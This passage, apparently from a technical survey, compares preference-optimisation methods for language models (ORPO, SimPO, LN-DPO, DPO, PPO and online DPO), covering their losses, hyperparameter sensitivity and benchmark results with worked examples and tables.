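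Their remedy, ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), adds a penalty to the SFT loss, so that one stage of training does both jobs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_c) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p(y_c)}{1-p(y_c)} - \log \frac{p(y_r)}{1-p(y_r)}\right), \qquad p(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, so $p(y)$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer. The second, weighted by λ, falls as the odds of the chosen answer, $p/(1-p)$, rise relative to those of the rejected one. ORPO uses no reference model. *RainbowPO* (2024), which tries to combine the improvements from many such methods, treats the SFT term as ORPO's regulariser.

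For the example pair, $p$ is 0.387 for the chosen answer and 0.497 for the rejected one, which gives odds of 0.63 and 0.99. The SFT term is 0.95 and the odds-ratio penalty is 0.94. With λ at 0.1, the total loss is 1.04, nearly all of it from the SFT term.

Hong and colleagues describe the odds as how much more likely the model is to write an answer than not to write it. That would be true if $p$ were the probability of the whole answer, but the model's actual chance of writing this chosen answer is about six in a billion. Their practical reason for using odds is more convincing. When they used a plain ratio of probabilities instead, training quickly drove down the probability of the rejected answers, which they considered too severe for a model still learning how to respond.

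ORPO's main result came from AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which GPT-4 Turbo chooses between a model's answers and its own. Mistral-7B trained with ORPO on UltraFeedback won 11.3% of the time, and 12.2% with a cleaned version of the data. Zephyr-β, made from the same base model with SFT and then DPO, won 11.0%. Each score has a standard error of about one point, so even the larger lead could be due to chance.

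The team also used a reward model trained on the same dataset as the models it judged. With 1.3-billion-parameter models, ORPO beat DPO in 71% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and 58% on UltraFeedback. With models a tenth of that size, ORPO lost to DPO on both datasets.

### SimPO: the average token

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, identified a mismatch between how DPO scores answers and how a model writes them. DPO's implicit reward compares the trained model with the reference model, but the reference model is not used after training. In almost half of the UltraFeedback pairs where a DPO-trained model's implicit reward favoured the chosen answer, the model gave the rejected answer a higher average log-probability per token.

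SimPO (simple preference optimization) uses that average as the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

In SimPO, β only scales the rewards, since there is no reference model to stay close to. The margin γ (gamma) is the amount by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected answer's. The loss continues to fall beyond this margin, so γ is not a stopping point as IPO's target is.

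SimPO's reward ranks the worked pair wrongly, while DPO's implicit reward already ranks it correctly, though by a modest margin. Under SimPO, the chosen answer averages −19/20 = −0.95 per token and the rejected one −21/30 = −0.70. At β = 2 the rewards are −1.9 and −1.4, so the chosen answer is 0.5 behind when it should be 1 ahead (γ = 1). The loss is $-\log\sigma(-1.5)$, or about 1.70.

SimPO's judgement of such a pair is debatable. The model is still 7.4 times more likely to write the chosen answer, since that depends on total log-probability, not the average. Meng and colleagues say only that the average approximately guides generation. The better argument for using the average is that total log-probability falls as an answer gets longer. If the chosen answer is longer, training with a loss based on totals has to inflate its token probabilities to compensate. When the team removed the division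 by length, the model wrote long, repetitive text and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. Removing only the margin reduced it to 16.8%.

Raising γ kept increasing the share of unseen pairs in which the chosen answer had the higher reward, but the win rate rose and then fell. Past a certain point, the model wrote worse answers even though it was still getting better at ranking existing ones.

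SimPO has no KL penalty. The SimPO paper reports that the model stayed reasonably close to its starting point anyway, helped by a low learning rate and varied data, but warns that the model could in principle degenerate. Dropping the reference model cut training time by about 20% compared with a standard DPO implementation.

They reported gains over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions. GPT-4 Turbo judged both benchmarks, comparing the models' answers with its own on AlpacaEval 2 and with an older GPT-4's on Arena-Hard. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's bias towards long answers. For the "base" columns, they ran SFT themselves and then trained on UltraFeedback. For the "instruct" columns, they started from a released chat model, sampled five answers to each prompt, and used a reward model to pick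 the best and worst.

| Method | Mistral 7B base | Mistral 7B instruct | Llama 3 8B base | Llama 3 8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 24.5% | 14.2% | 33.1% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

Every method improved on SFT, but IPO, KTO and ORPO did worse than DPO in all four columns. Meng and colleagues say that many DPO variants show no advantage over the original. Their results support SimPO but count against the broader idea that fixing a fault in DPO's loss reliably produces a better model.

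Human votes also provide some evidence for SimPO. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model rose from 36th place to 25th after SimPO training and ranked first among models under 10 billion parameters. This shows that users liked the model better after the training, but not that SimPO improved it more than DPO would have, because the votes compared it with the original Gemma and other public models rather than a DPO-trained Gemma.

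Other variants, including LN-DPO, R-DPO and SamPO, also change how the loss treats length.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The methods also differ in whether they score the two answers together or separately. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines a loss as pairwise if it depends on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. DPO, IPO, SimPO and the preference term in ORPO are pairwise. A pointwise loss raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's regardless of the gap. KTO's formula is pointwise, apart from the shared reference point $z_0$.

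If the worked pair's log-probabilities fell to −22 and −24, the DPO loss would stay the same, as the previous section showed, and the IPO loss would too. With $z_0$ still at 0, the KTO loss would rise from 0.475 to 0.550 for the chosen answer and fall from 0.426 to 0.354 for the rejected one. These changes nearly cancel here, but a dataset of single labels might contain only one of the answers.

A pairwise loss can improve even while the chosen answer's probability falls. A pointwise loss responds to that fall, but also to anything that shifts the scores of all the answers to a prompt together, such as an unusual topic. Those shifts cancel out in a pairwise loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the differences they found between methods to such prompt-specific biases. In their experiments, the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses mattered more than whether an answer was scored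 by its probability relative to the reference model or by its odds.

### Tuning in the original comparisons

These methods are sensitive to their hyperparameters, and the original studies did not always tune DPO as carefully as the new method. ORPO is the clearest case. Hong and colleagues used a different λ for each of their larger ORPO models (0.1, 0.2 and 0.25) but kept DPO's β at 0.1. They also trained DPO with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the default in the original DPO paper. One of their DPO models, based on Llama 2, produced output they could not evaluate. Another, based on Phi-2, won 0.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 6.4% for ORPO. These results suggest failed training runs more than a limit of DPO.

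The KTO study was fairer in one respect, because it used DPO's default learning rate for both methods. This probably held KTO back, since the study found that KTO usually works best at 2 to 10 times DPO's rate. But the study reports only one GSM8K score for DPO, while its scores for KTO range from 43% to 54% across several values of β and $\lambda_D$. KTO's lead could therefore be from 3 to 14 points depending on its settings, before any tuning of DPO. Meng and colleagues found a similar lead of 17 points when they started from their own Mistral SFT model, but KTO was slightly behind DPO when they started from the released chat model.

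Meng and colleagues wrote that earlier work may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported weak baselines, and they searched for good settings for every method in their table. The search was still uneven. They tried four learning rates for each method, but 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO and only three values of β for DPO. Their highest learning rate was one millionth, well below the five millionths that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO and the eight millionths that Hong and colleagues used for ORPO, so the table may understate how well both methods perform.

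When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned a range of these methods using the same procedure, most of the reported advantages disappeared, and the alternatives performed about as well as DPO or worse.

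## The case for judging a method by its typical result, not its best

Careful tuning removes most of the reported gaps between these methods, but few developers have the resources to tune so thoroughly. Ahrabian and colleagues, at the University of Southern California and Microsoft, therefore argue that comparing each method's best runs is of little use to most users. A developer with a small budget needs to know which method is likely to do better after only a few attempts.

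Comparing methods by their typical results can favour a different method than comparing them by their best. Suppose method A scores 10 at one setting in ten and 5 at all the others, while method B always scores 8. A developer who tries one random setting gets 5.5 on average from A, so B is the better choice. If the developer tries eight random settings and keeps the best result, A's average rises to 7.8, still below B's. With nine tries it reaches 8.1, which makes A the better choice, provided the developer can tell which run was best.

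### The search

Ahrabian and colleagues trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF with DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, their own length-normalised version of DPO. They took test prompts from HH-RLHF and scored the answers with the OpenAssistant reward model. Using different datasets for training and testing imitates releasing a model to the public, where users' questions resemble the training data but come from elsewhere.

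They first tuned the SFT model, so that every method started from a good checkpoint. For each method they then tried one or three passes over the data and four learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, in every combination with these values:

| Method | β | γ | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | none | 40 |
| LN-DPO | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 | none | 48 |
| SimPO | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 192 |

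That makes 280 combinations in all, which the team ran on a cluster of 256 GPUs. Few developers could search on that scale.

### LN-DPO

DPO's implicit reward adds up a change in log-probability for every token, so it varies more for long answers than for short ones. LN-DPO divides each answer's total change, $\Delta(y)$, by its number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\,\Delta(y_c) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\,\Delta(y_r)\right)$$

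Collecting the reference model's terms at the end turns this into SimPO's loss, except that the margin γ is no longer a constant. Each pair has its own:

$$\gamma(x, y_c, y_r) = \beta\left(\frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|} - \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}{|y_r|}\right)$$

The margin is β times the gap between the reference model's average log-probabilities per token. The study's equation omits the β, so it gives the wrong margin everywhere in the grid except at β = 1.

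In the worked pair from the earlier sections, the chosen answer's log-probability rose by 1 over 20 tokens and the rejected one's fell by 3 over 30, for average changes of +0.05 and −0.10 per token. At β = 2, the scaled gap is 0.30 and the loss is 0.554. The reference model averaged −1.0 per token on the chosen answer and −0.6 on the rejected one, so this pair's margin is 2 × (−0.4) = −0.8. Without the β, the margin would be −0.4, and the loss with that margin included would be 0.744.

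A negative margin makes LN-DPO's loss on this pair much lower than SimPO's, which was 1.70 with γ at 1. SimPO's loss falls to 0.693, the value for a coin toss, only when the reward for the chosen answer is 1 ahead. LN-DPO's loss is already 0.693 when the chosen answer is 0.8 behind, the same gap as under the reference model.

LN-DPO sets larger margins for pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly and smaller ones for the rest. Ahrabian and colleagues expect the smaller margins to help because some of those pairs may be mislabelled, so LN-DPO could be less prone to overfitting. They did not test this with deliberately wrong labels. The smaller margins are a drawback when the label is right and the reference model is wrong, because LN-DPO, like DPO, can then reach a low loss while still favouring the rejected answer.

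Meng and colleagues added length-normalised DPO to their SimPO comparisons in July 2024, and developers soon adopted it. *Tulu 3* (2024) compares DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, each used to train an early version of the model on UltraFeedback. It reports that only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall, so the team tuned it further. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, follows the Tülu recipe and sets β to 5 for seven of its eight models. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same value for OLMo 2.

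Ahrabian and colleagues never tried a β as high as 5, and most of their best LN-DPO models had values between 1 and 2. Answer length may explain the difference. LN-DPO divides β by length, so a β of 5 on a 500-token answer gives each token the same weight as a β of 1.2 on a 120-token answer. Ahrabian and colleagues suspect that a difference in the average length of the training answers also explains why SimPO did best at lower values of β than Meng and colleagues had found.

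### Close at the peak, further apart below it

The methods' best results were close. LN-DPO's and SimPO's figures are changes relative to DPO's, and all scores come from the OpenAssistant reward model.

| | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1.6 | +0.3% | +2.7% |
| Mean length (tokens) | 119.8 | −15.9% | −22.9% |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | 55.0 | −26.0% | −20.7% |
| KL divergence per token | 0.5 | −17.7% | −3.6% |
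| Win rate against the dataset's chosen answer | 77.1% | +0.8% | +3.1% |
| Win rate against the SFT model | 60.7% | +2.1% | +5.0% |

SimPO's win rate against the SFT model works out at about 63.7%, three points above DPO's. The two differed more in length, with SimPO's answers more than a fifth shorter than DPO's. All three methods beat the dataset's chosen answers more often than they beat the SFT model, which suggests that the chosen answers were weaker than the SFT model's.

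Averages can hide a few extreme scores, so the team also compared the models prompt by prompt, once with each method's best run and once with the run that beat 75% of that method's other settings. Each cell gives the first method's share of wins, then the second's. The remaining few percent are presumably ties.

| | Best runs | Runs at the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| DPO against LN-DPO | 49.04% – 49.47% | 45.72% – 51.77% |
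| DPO against SimPO | 47.51% – 51.12% | 44.33% – 54.34% |
| LN-DPO against SimPO | 46.43% – 51.09% | 47.28% – 50.13% |

A run at the 75th percentile is better than typical, but it is what a developer can expect on average from trying three settings at random and keeping the best. With a budget of about three runs, DPO won 44.33% of comparisons with SimPO, compared with 47.51% when both had an exhaustive search. DPO did even worse further down the distribution, and a relatively large share of its runs scored below the SFT model they started from.

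SimPO's small lead in the comparison of best runs should be discounted further. The same reward model picked each method's best run and then scored it, and SimPO had 192 runs to DPO's 40, so it had more chances to score high by luck. Having more runs does not by itself raise the 75th percentile, so comparing the methods at that point is fairer in this respect.

The study became less critical of DPO between versions. The first version, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024), says in its abstract that DPO's answers are regularly long, of poorer quality and hardly different from the SFT model's. It also says that SimPO and LN-DPO beat DPO "across the board" at their peaks, and recommends SimPO as the best starting point. According to the April 2025 abstract, the three methods "perform similarly at their peak" but differ in how their performance changes away from that peak.

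The published wording fits the data better. A split of 49.04% to 49.47% is practically a tie. DPO's best model also had the highest KL divergence of the three, so it was not close to the SFT model, though DPO's weaker runs were.

### Why many DPO runs barely moved

Among the very best runs, SimPO and LN-DPO had lower KL divergences than DPO, but across the top 10% of settings, DPO's was the lowest. DPO also had poorer scores there, so its low divergence was not the strength it can be when answers improve. Ahrabian and colleagues concluded that many DPO runs had learned little beyond what the SFT model already did.

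The high values of β in DPO's grid are a likely reason. DPO gives each pair a weight that starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.05 once the scaled margin reaches 3. At β = 0.5, this happens when the log-probabilities of the two answers have moved apart by 6. If both answers have 120 tokens, that takes a change of only about 0.025 in each token's log-probability, or roughly 2.5% in its probability. After that, the pair has little effect on training. At β = 0.01, the same margin requires a separation of 300, or 1.25 per token, so the pair continues to affect training for much longer. Low learning rates and a single pass over the data would further limit how much the model changes.

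This matches the team's finding that lower values of β gave DPO higher scores. But the results at those values also varied more with the other settings, so the team recommended a β of 0.05 as a compromise between quality and stability.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, describes a second way in which β can stall training. If $m$ is the margin before scaling by β, the slope of DPO's loss with respect to $m$ has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. So β also multiplies the size of each update, as a learning rate does. Suppose training effectively stops when this slope falls below some small tolerance τ. The margin at which it stops is then

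$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau$$

When β is below 2τ, training makes no real progress. The final margin is largest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks as β rises further. On this account, lowering β lets the model move further from the reference model only up to a point.

Kruzhilov saw this pattern when training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset. The KL divergence per token was 0.83 at β = 0.002, 0.54 at β = 0.01, and close to zero at the smallest values of β. Those runs used plain gradient descent, though. Most developers use AdamW, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients and so cancels the extra factor of β almost entirely between β = 0.01 and 0.2. If Ahrabian and colleagues used AdamW, a dead zone at low β is unlikely to explain their stalled runs, and the early loss of weight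 at high β is the better explanation.

### The method or the grid?

A method's typical performance depends on which settings count as typical, and the three grids are not equivalent. DPO's β covers a 50-fold range, LN-DPO's a 3.5-fold range and SimPO's a 2.5-fold range. The grids also differ in scale because LN-DPO normalises by answer length. For a 120-token answer, its β values of 1 to 3.5 weight each token as DPO would with β between about 0.008 and 0.029. Only the lowest of DPO's five values lies in that interval. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) also notes that normalising by length effectively lowers β. In its tests, adding the normalisation to another variant of DPO lowered scores on the chat benchmarks MT-Bench and Arena-Hard.

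DPO's average in the robustness study includes many runs at high β, and the other two grids had no equivalent runs. Such high values aren't absurd, since the original DPO study used β = 0.5 for summarisation. But a developer who knew to start with β between 0.01 and 0.1 would probably get better results than the full distribution suggests.

The width of the grid does not fully explain why DPO's scores varied more than LN-DPO's. At a fixed low β, DPO's scores varied considerably with the learning rate and the number of passes. LN-DPO's whole grid corresponds to low values of β, yet its scores varied less. This suggests that dividing by length steadies the training, at least on this data.

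SimPO's apparent robustness is harder to generalise. *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that its β is difficult to set because it controls both how strongly training corrects badly ranked pairs and how soon well-ranked pairs stop having much effect. For a pair whose average log-probabilities already differ by 0.5, the gradient is nearly zero at β = 10 but still appreciable at β = 5. Ahrabian and colleagues tested β only up to 2.5, so they would not have seen this effect. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports a search over four pairs of β and γ, with β from 2 to 10, on the SFT version of Tülu 3. SimPO's best average over 11 benchmarks was about one point below DPO's. Most of those benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning or code, so the result is better evidence about capability than about what people like.

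SimPO also has a practical advantage and a risk that the scores do not reflect. It trained in almost half the time, so the same computing time would allow nearly twice as many runs, though computing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance would narrow that gap. But SimPO also moved furthest from the SFT model per token across most of the runs. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest LN-DPO for developers who worry that this drift will damage the model's other abilities, though they did not measure those abilities.

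This evidence comes from one language model, one pair of datasets and one automatic judge. The judge is a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, which the team chose partly because it was small enough to score so many runs. No person compared any of the trained models' answers. The study shows how reliably each method raises the judge's scores on safety and helpfulness prompts. If the judge gives higher scores to answers of a certain length or style, a method that consistently produces such answers will look robust whether or not people prefer them.

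### β and the learning rate together

Later experiments confirm that DPO is sensitive to its settings, even in a narrower range. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and β together on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their main results use a larger Qwen3 model as the judge. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they tried learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁶ and values of β from 0.01 to 0.08. The best and worst of these runs were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the best should win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst.

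The best DPO run scored 176 points above the SFT model, a win rate of 73.3%, and the worst runs scored below the SFT model. By the same formula, SimPO's lead over DPO at the 75th percentile in the robustness study is about 35 points. The comparison is rough because the models and judges differ, but the choice of settings seems to matter far more than the choice between DPO and SimPO. Mahadik and colleagues tested only DPO and trained each setting once, so their results do not show whether LN-DPO or SimPO would have varied less.

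*Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) varied the learning rate and β together in DPO for editing molecules. A higher learning rate led to bigger and more successful edits, but the results resembled the original molecule less. A higher β had the opposite effect. A β that seems best at one learning rate may therefore be too low or too high at another.

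A developer also cannot find the right combination by watching the loss. DPO's loss depends only on the product of β and the margin, so runs with different values of β can have the same loss but behave differently. Again using plain gradient descent, Kruzhilov trained one model with β = 0.01 and another with double the β and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were almost identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the judge, differed by about 14 points. Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant. This makes the losses comparable without changing the ideal model, and it separates β's effect on the size of the updates from its effect on the preferences. Kruzhilov does not present the change as a better method.

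Mahadik and colleagues found the same problem with AdamW. At every model size, the setting with the lowest validation loss fell well short of the best one, and at the smallest size it was the worst for chat.

Settings that work well for one model or dataset can also do badly on another. The best overall setting that Mahadik and colleagues found for their 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst for their 4-billion-parameter model, out of the nine settings they tried on both. Similarly, the best setting for OLMo 3's training data was the worst of nine on UltraFeedback for both the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. These results weaken the specific advice in the robustness study, such as a β of 1.0 to 1.5 and a γ of about 1.2 for SimPO, but they strengthen the case for a robust method, because developers cannot simply copy the settings that someone else found.

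Some researchers have tried to remove the search instead. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) reviews several such methods. β-DPO adjusts β during training based on the quality of the pairs, but its filter for outlying pairs has its own setting. ε-DPO adjusts β separately for each pair, within a range whose size the developer must choose.

Shorter trial runs may be more practical. In the experiments of Mahadik and colleagues, the ranking of settings after 30% of training resembled the final ranking, with correlations from 0.63 for the largest model to 0.90 for the second smallest. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the setting that led at that stage was also the best at the end. Trying nine settings for 30% of a run each takes as much computing as 2.7 full runs, not counting the work of judging the answers. A developer with enough computing for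 three full runs could therefore try more settings than Ahrabian and colleagues assumed, which would make DPO's best results easier to reach.

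## The case for fresh samples and separate reward models

Even with a better loss or better settings, DPO still learns from a fixed set of pairs. Some researchers argue that this is the main limit on DPO and its variants. As the model changes, it starts to write answers that are unlike those in the dataset and that nobody has rated. On this view, a developer who wants answers that people like needs fresh samples and something to score them, as in RLHF.

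### Three answers, two of them rated

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which a rater preferred A to B. The table shows a reference model and two models that training might produce, with β = 0.1.

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.693 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 81% | 9% | 10% | 0.589 | 0.33 |
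| Model 2 | 9% | 1% | 90% | 0.589 | 1.79 |

Models 1 and 2 are both nine times as likely to write A as B, so they have the same DPO loss. Their IPO loss is also the same because it depends on the same ratio. But Model 2 nearly always writes C, an answer nobody rated, which could be excellent or gibberish. The chosen answer, A, has also become less likely, as happens in real training.

In RLHF, a model that drifted towards C would generate it often during training. The reward model would score C each time, and the KL penalty would be more than five times as large for Model 2 as for Model 1. The reward model was trained on the same single comparison, so its score for C is a guess. A high score would pull the model towards C, but the KL penalty would limit how far it moved.

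Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, gave a more extreme version, in which the reference model never writes C. A model that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time still minimises the DPO loss. RLHF cannot produce this model, because the KL penalty on an answer that the reference model never writes is infinite. They also proved that, in general, every model RLHF can reach from a set of pairs minimises the DPO loss, but RLHF cannot reach every model that minimises the DPO loss. DPO can therefore end up with any fault that RLHF picks up by exploiting its reward model, and with other faults too.

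The proof shows what the loss allows, which may differ from what training produces. The more extreme example also violates the assumption in DPO's derivation that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. In the table's example, if each answer had its own adjustable score, training on the pair would raise A's score and lower B's by the same amount, and C would become slightly less likely. The danger arises in real networks, where all answers share the same weights, so training on two answers can also change the probability of a third.

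Xu and colleagues looked for this effect in small neural networks, using eight prompts and eight possible answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some answers outside the dataset too highly, but the KL penalty helped PPO keep their probabilities low, and PPO learned the best answers.

### PPO against DPO

The same team then compared the methods on language models. On SafeRLHF, they started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had been trained on a different dataset, Alpaca, to follow instructions. They scored the answers with the two evaluation models released with SafeRLHF, one for helpfulness and one for harm. By this measure, 41.6% of the starting model's answers were safe, compared with 55.4% after DPO and 99.5% after PPO.

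Xu and colleagues suspected that DPO suffered because the starting model's own answers were unlike those in the pairs. Fine-tuning the model on SafeRLHF's safe answers before DPO raised the safety rate to 71.8%. Dropping the pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. Also dropping the pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, but made the model much less helpful. Finally, they had the model write new answers, labelled them with a reward model, trained with DPO and repeated the cycle. After four rounds of this iterative DPO, the safety rate was 99.9%, though the helpfulness score was still well below PPO's.

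On the general dialogue dataset HH-RLHF, PPO's answers scored an average of 0.718, iterative DPO's 0.678 and DPO's 0.611, as measured by an OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to DPO's by 42% to 30%, with the rest tied. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%.

PPO's largest advantage was in programming, where test cases showed whether a program worked. A 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 15.2% of problems from coding competitions after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO it solved none, and its programs were often meaningless, which suggests that training had broken the model. The results on APPS, an easier set of problems, are stronger evidence of PPO's advantage. There, iterative DPO used the same test cases as PPO to label its own fresh programs, but it solved 34.2% of the introductory problems, compared with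 38.6% for the SFT model and 44.4% for PPO.

PPO needed careful tuning to achieve that result. A basic version solved only 18.0% of those introductory problems. The team had to rescale the reward signal, use much larger batches and gradually update the reference model towards the trained one. In dialogue, though, even the basic version scored 0.706, well above DPO.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a smaller gap. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on five preference datasets, using the same pairs from each for DPO and for PPO's reward model. They then averaged scores on 11 benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning, code or safety. Language models judged the open-ended answers in two of them, AlpacaEval 1 and 2.

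PPO beat DPO by 0.7 points on average. It led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead in safety came almost entirely from one dataset; on the other four, the two methods were within a point of each other. On AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark closest to a test of preference, PPO led by an average of 3.4 points. With HH-RLHF, whose labels come from crowdworkers, the overall averages were 57.9 for PPO and 57.8 for DPO.

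The choice of data mattered more than the choice between PPO and DPO. Among the same five datasets, DPO's average ranged from 54.7 with votes from Chatbot Arena to 61.0 with UltraFeedback, a spread nine times PPO's lead. These averages measure benchmark performance, so a dataset can record people's choices faithfully and still lower them. UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, while the Chatbot Arena votes came from real users. Training on those votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers.

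A better reward model helped PPO less than expected. Ivison and colleagues tested reward models by using each one to select the best of 16 answers from the SFT model. This selection raised scores by 5.8 points with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and by 10.3 points with a 70-billion-parameter one. Yet PPO training with the larger model raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through better scores in school mathematics.

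### The same loss with fixed and fresh pairs

Comparisons of PPO with DPO change both the loss and the source of the answers at once. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. In place of human raters, they used an 11-billion-parameter model trained on existing preference data. This model relabelled the pairs in four datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations.

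The team at Google DeepMind used the relabelled pairs directly for offline training. For online training, they fitted a smaller preference model, with 770 million parameters, to the same pairs and used it to label new answers as the language model wrote them, so online training had no extra information from the judge. The team also tried many settings for offline training but only one for online training, though earlier work had tuned that one for summarisation.

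Models trained online still generally won more comparisons at a given KL divergence, and the best of them beat the best offline models on all four datasets. The gap was widest for summaries and helpfulness. With both kinds of training, win rates rose and then fell as the model moved further from its starting point, because neither the preference model nor the fixed pairs matched the judge's preferences exactly.

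Tang and colleagues next tested the coverage argument by saving every pair that an online run had generated, shuffling them and using them as a fixed dataset. The dataset covered the same answers as the online run, yet offline training improved little, except on Chatbot Arena. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. A pair seems to help when the model trains on it at a stage where it is likely to write something similar, so it is not enough for the dataset to contain the right answers somewhere.

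Even with high-quality answers from the finished online model on both sides of every pair, offline training produced models only slightly better than the SFT model. Pairs worked better when at least one answer came from the SFT model, where training starts.

Two further tests limit the claim. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a simpler loss that only trains the model to imitate the winner of each pair, training on the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as online training. So part of the problem comes from combining out-of-date pairs with a pairwise loss. The gap between online and ordinary offline training also narrowed, but slowly, as models grew to 11 billion parameters.

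A reward model adds no information to the comparisons, so it is odd that it can help. Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations and found most support for the idea that, for many tasks, recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. A fairly simple reward model can then learn the task from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning has to search only among language models that are best for some simple reward, a restriction that offline training lacks. If this explanation is right, a reward model should help little where judging an answer is as hard as writing it. Tang and colleagues' results fit the first part of the explanation, because their preference model judged pairs more accurately than a language model of the same size trained offline.

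### Running DPO on fresh pairs

The DPO loss does not require old answers. A developer can have the model write several answers to each prompt, use a reward model to pick the best and worst, take a DPO step on that pair and repeat. Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO did this in a few large rounds. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the answers were refreshed.

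The team, mostly at Meta, started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model and used real user prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers. In online DPO, the model being trained wrote new ones at every step. In "semi-online" DPO, the model writing the answers was updated with the latest weights every 5 or 10 steps. The same reward model, Athene-RM-8B, chose the pairs in all three versions. The team also ran GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a relative of PPO that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

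The table gives scores in per cent from two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The AlpacaEval 2 figures include an adjustment for answer length.

| | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
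| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

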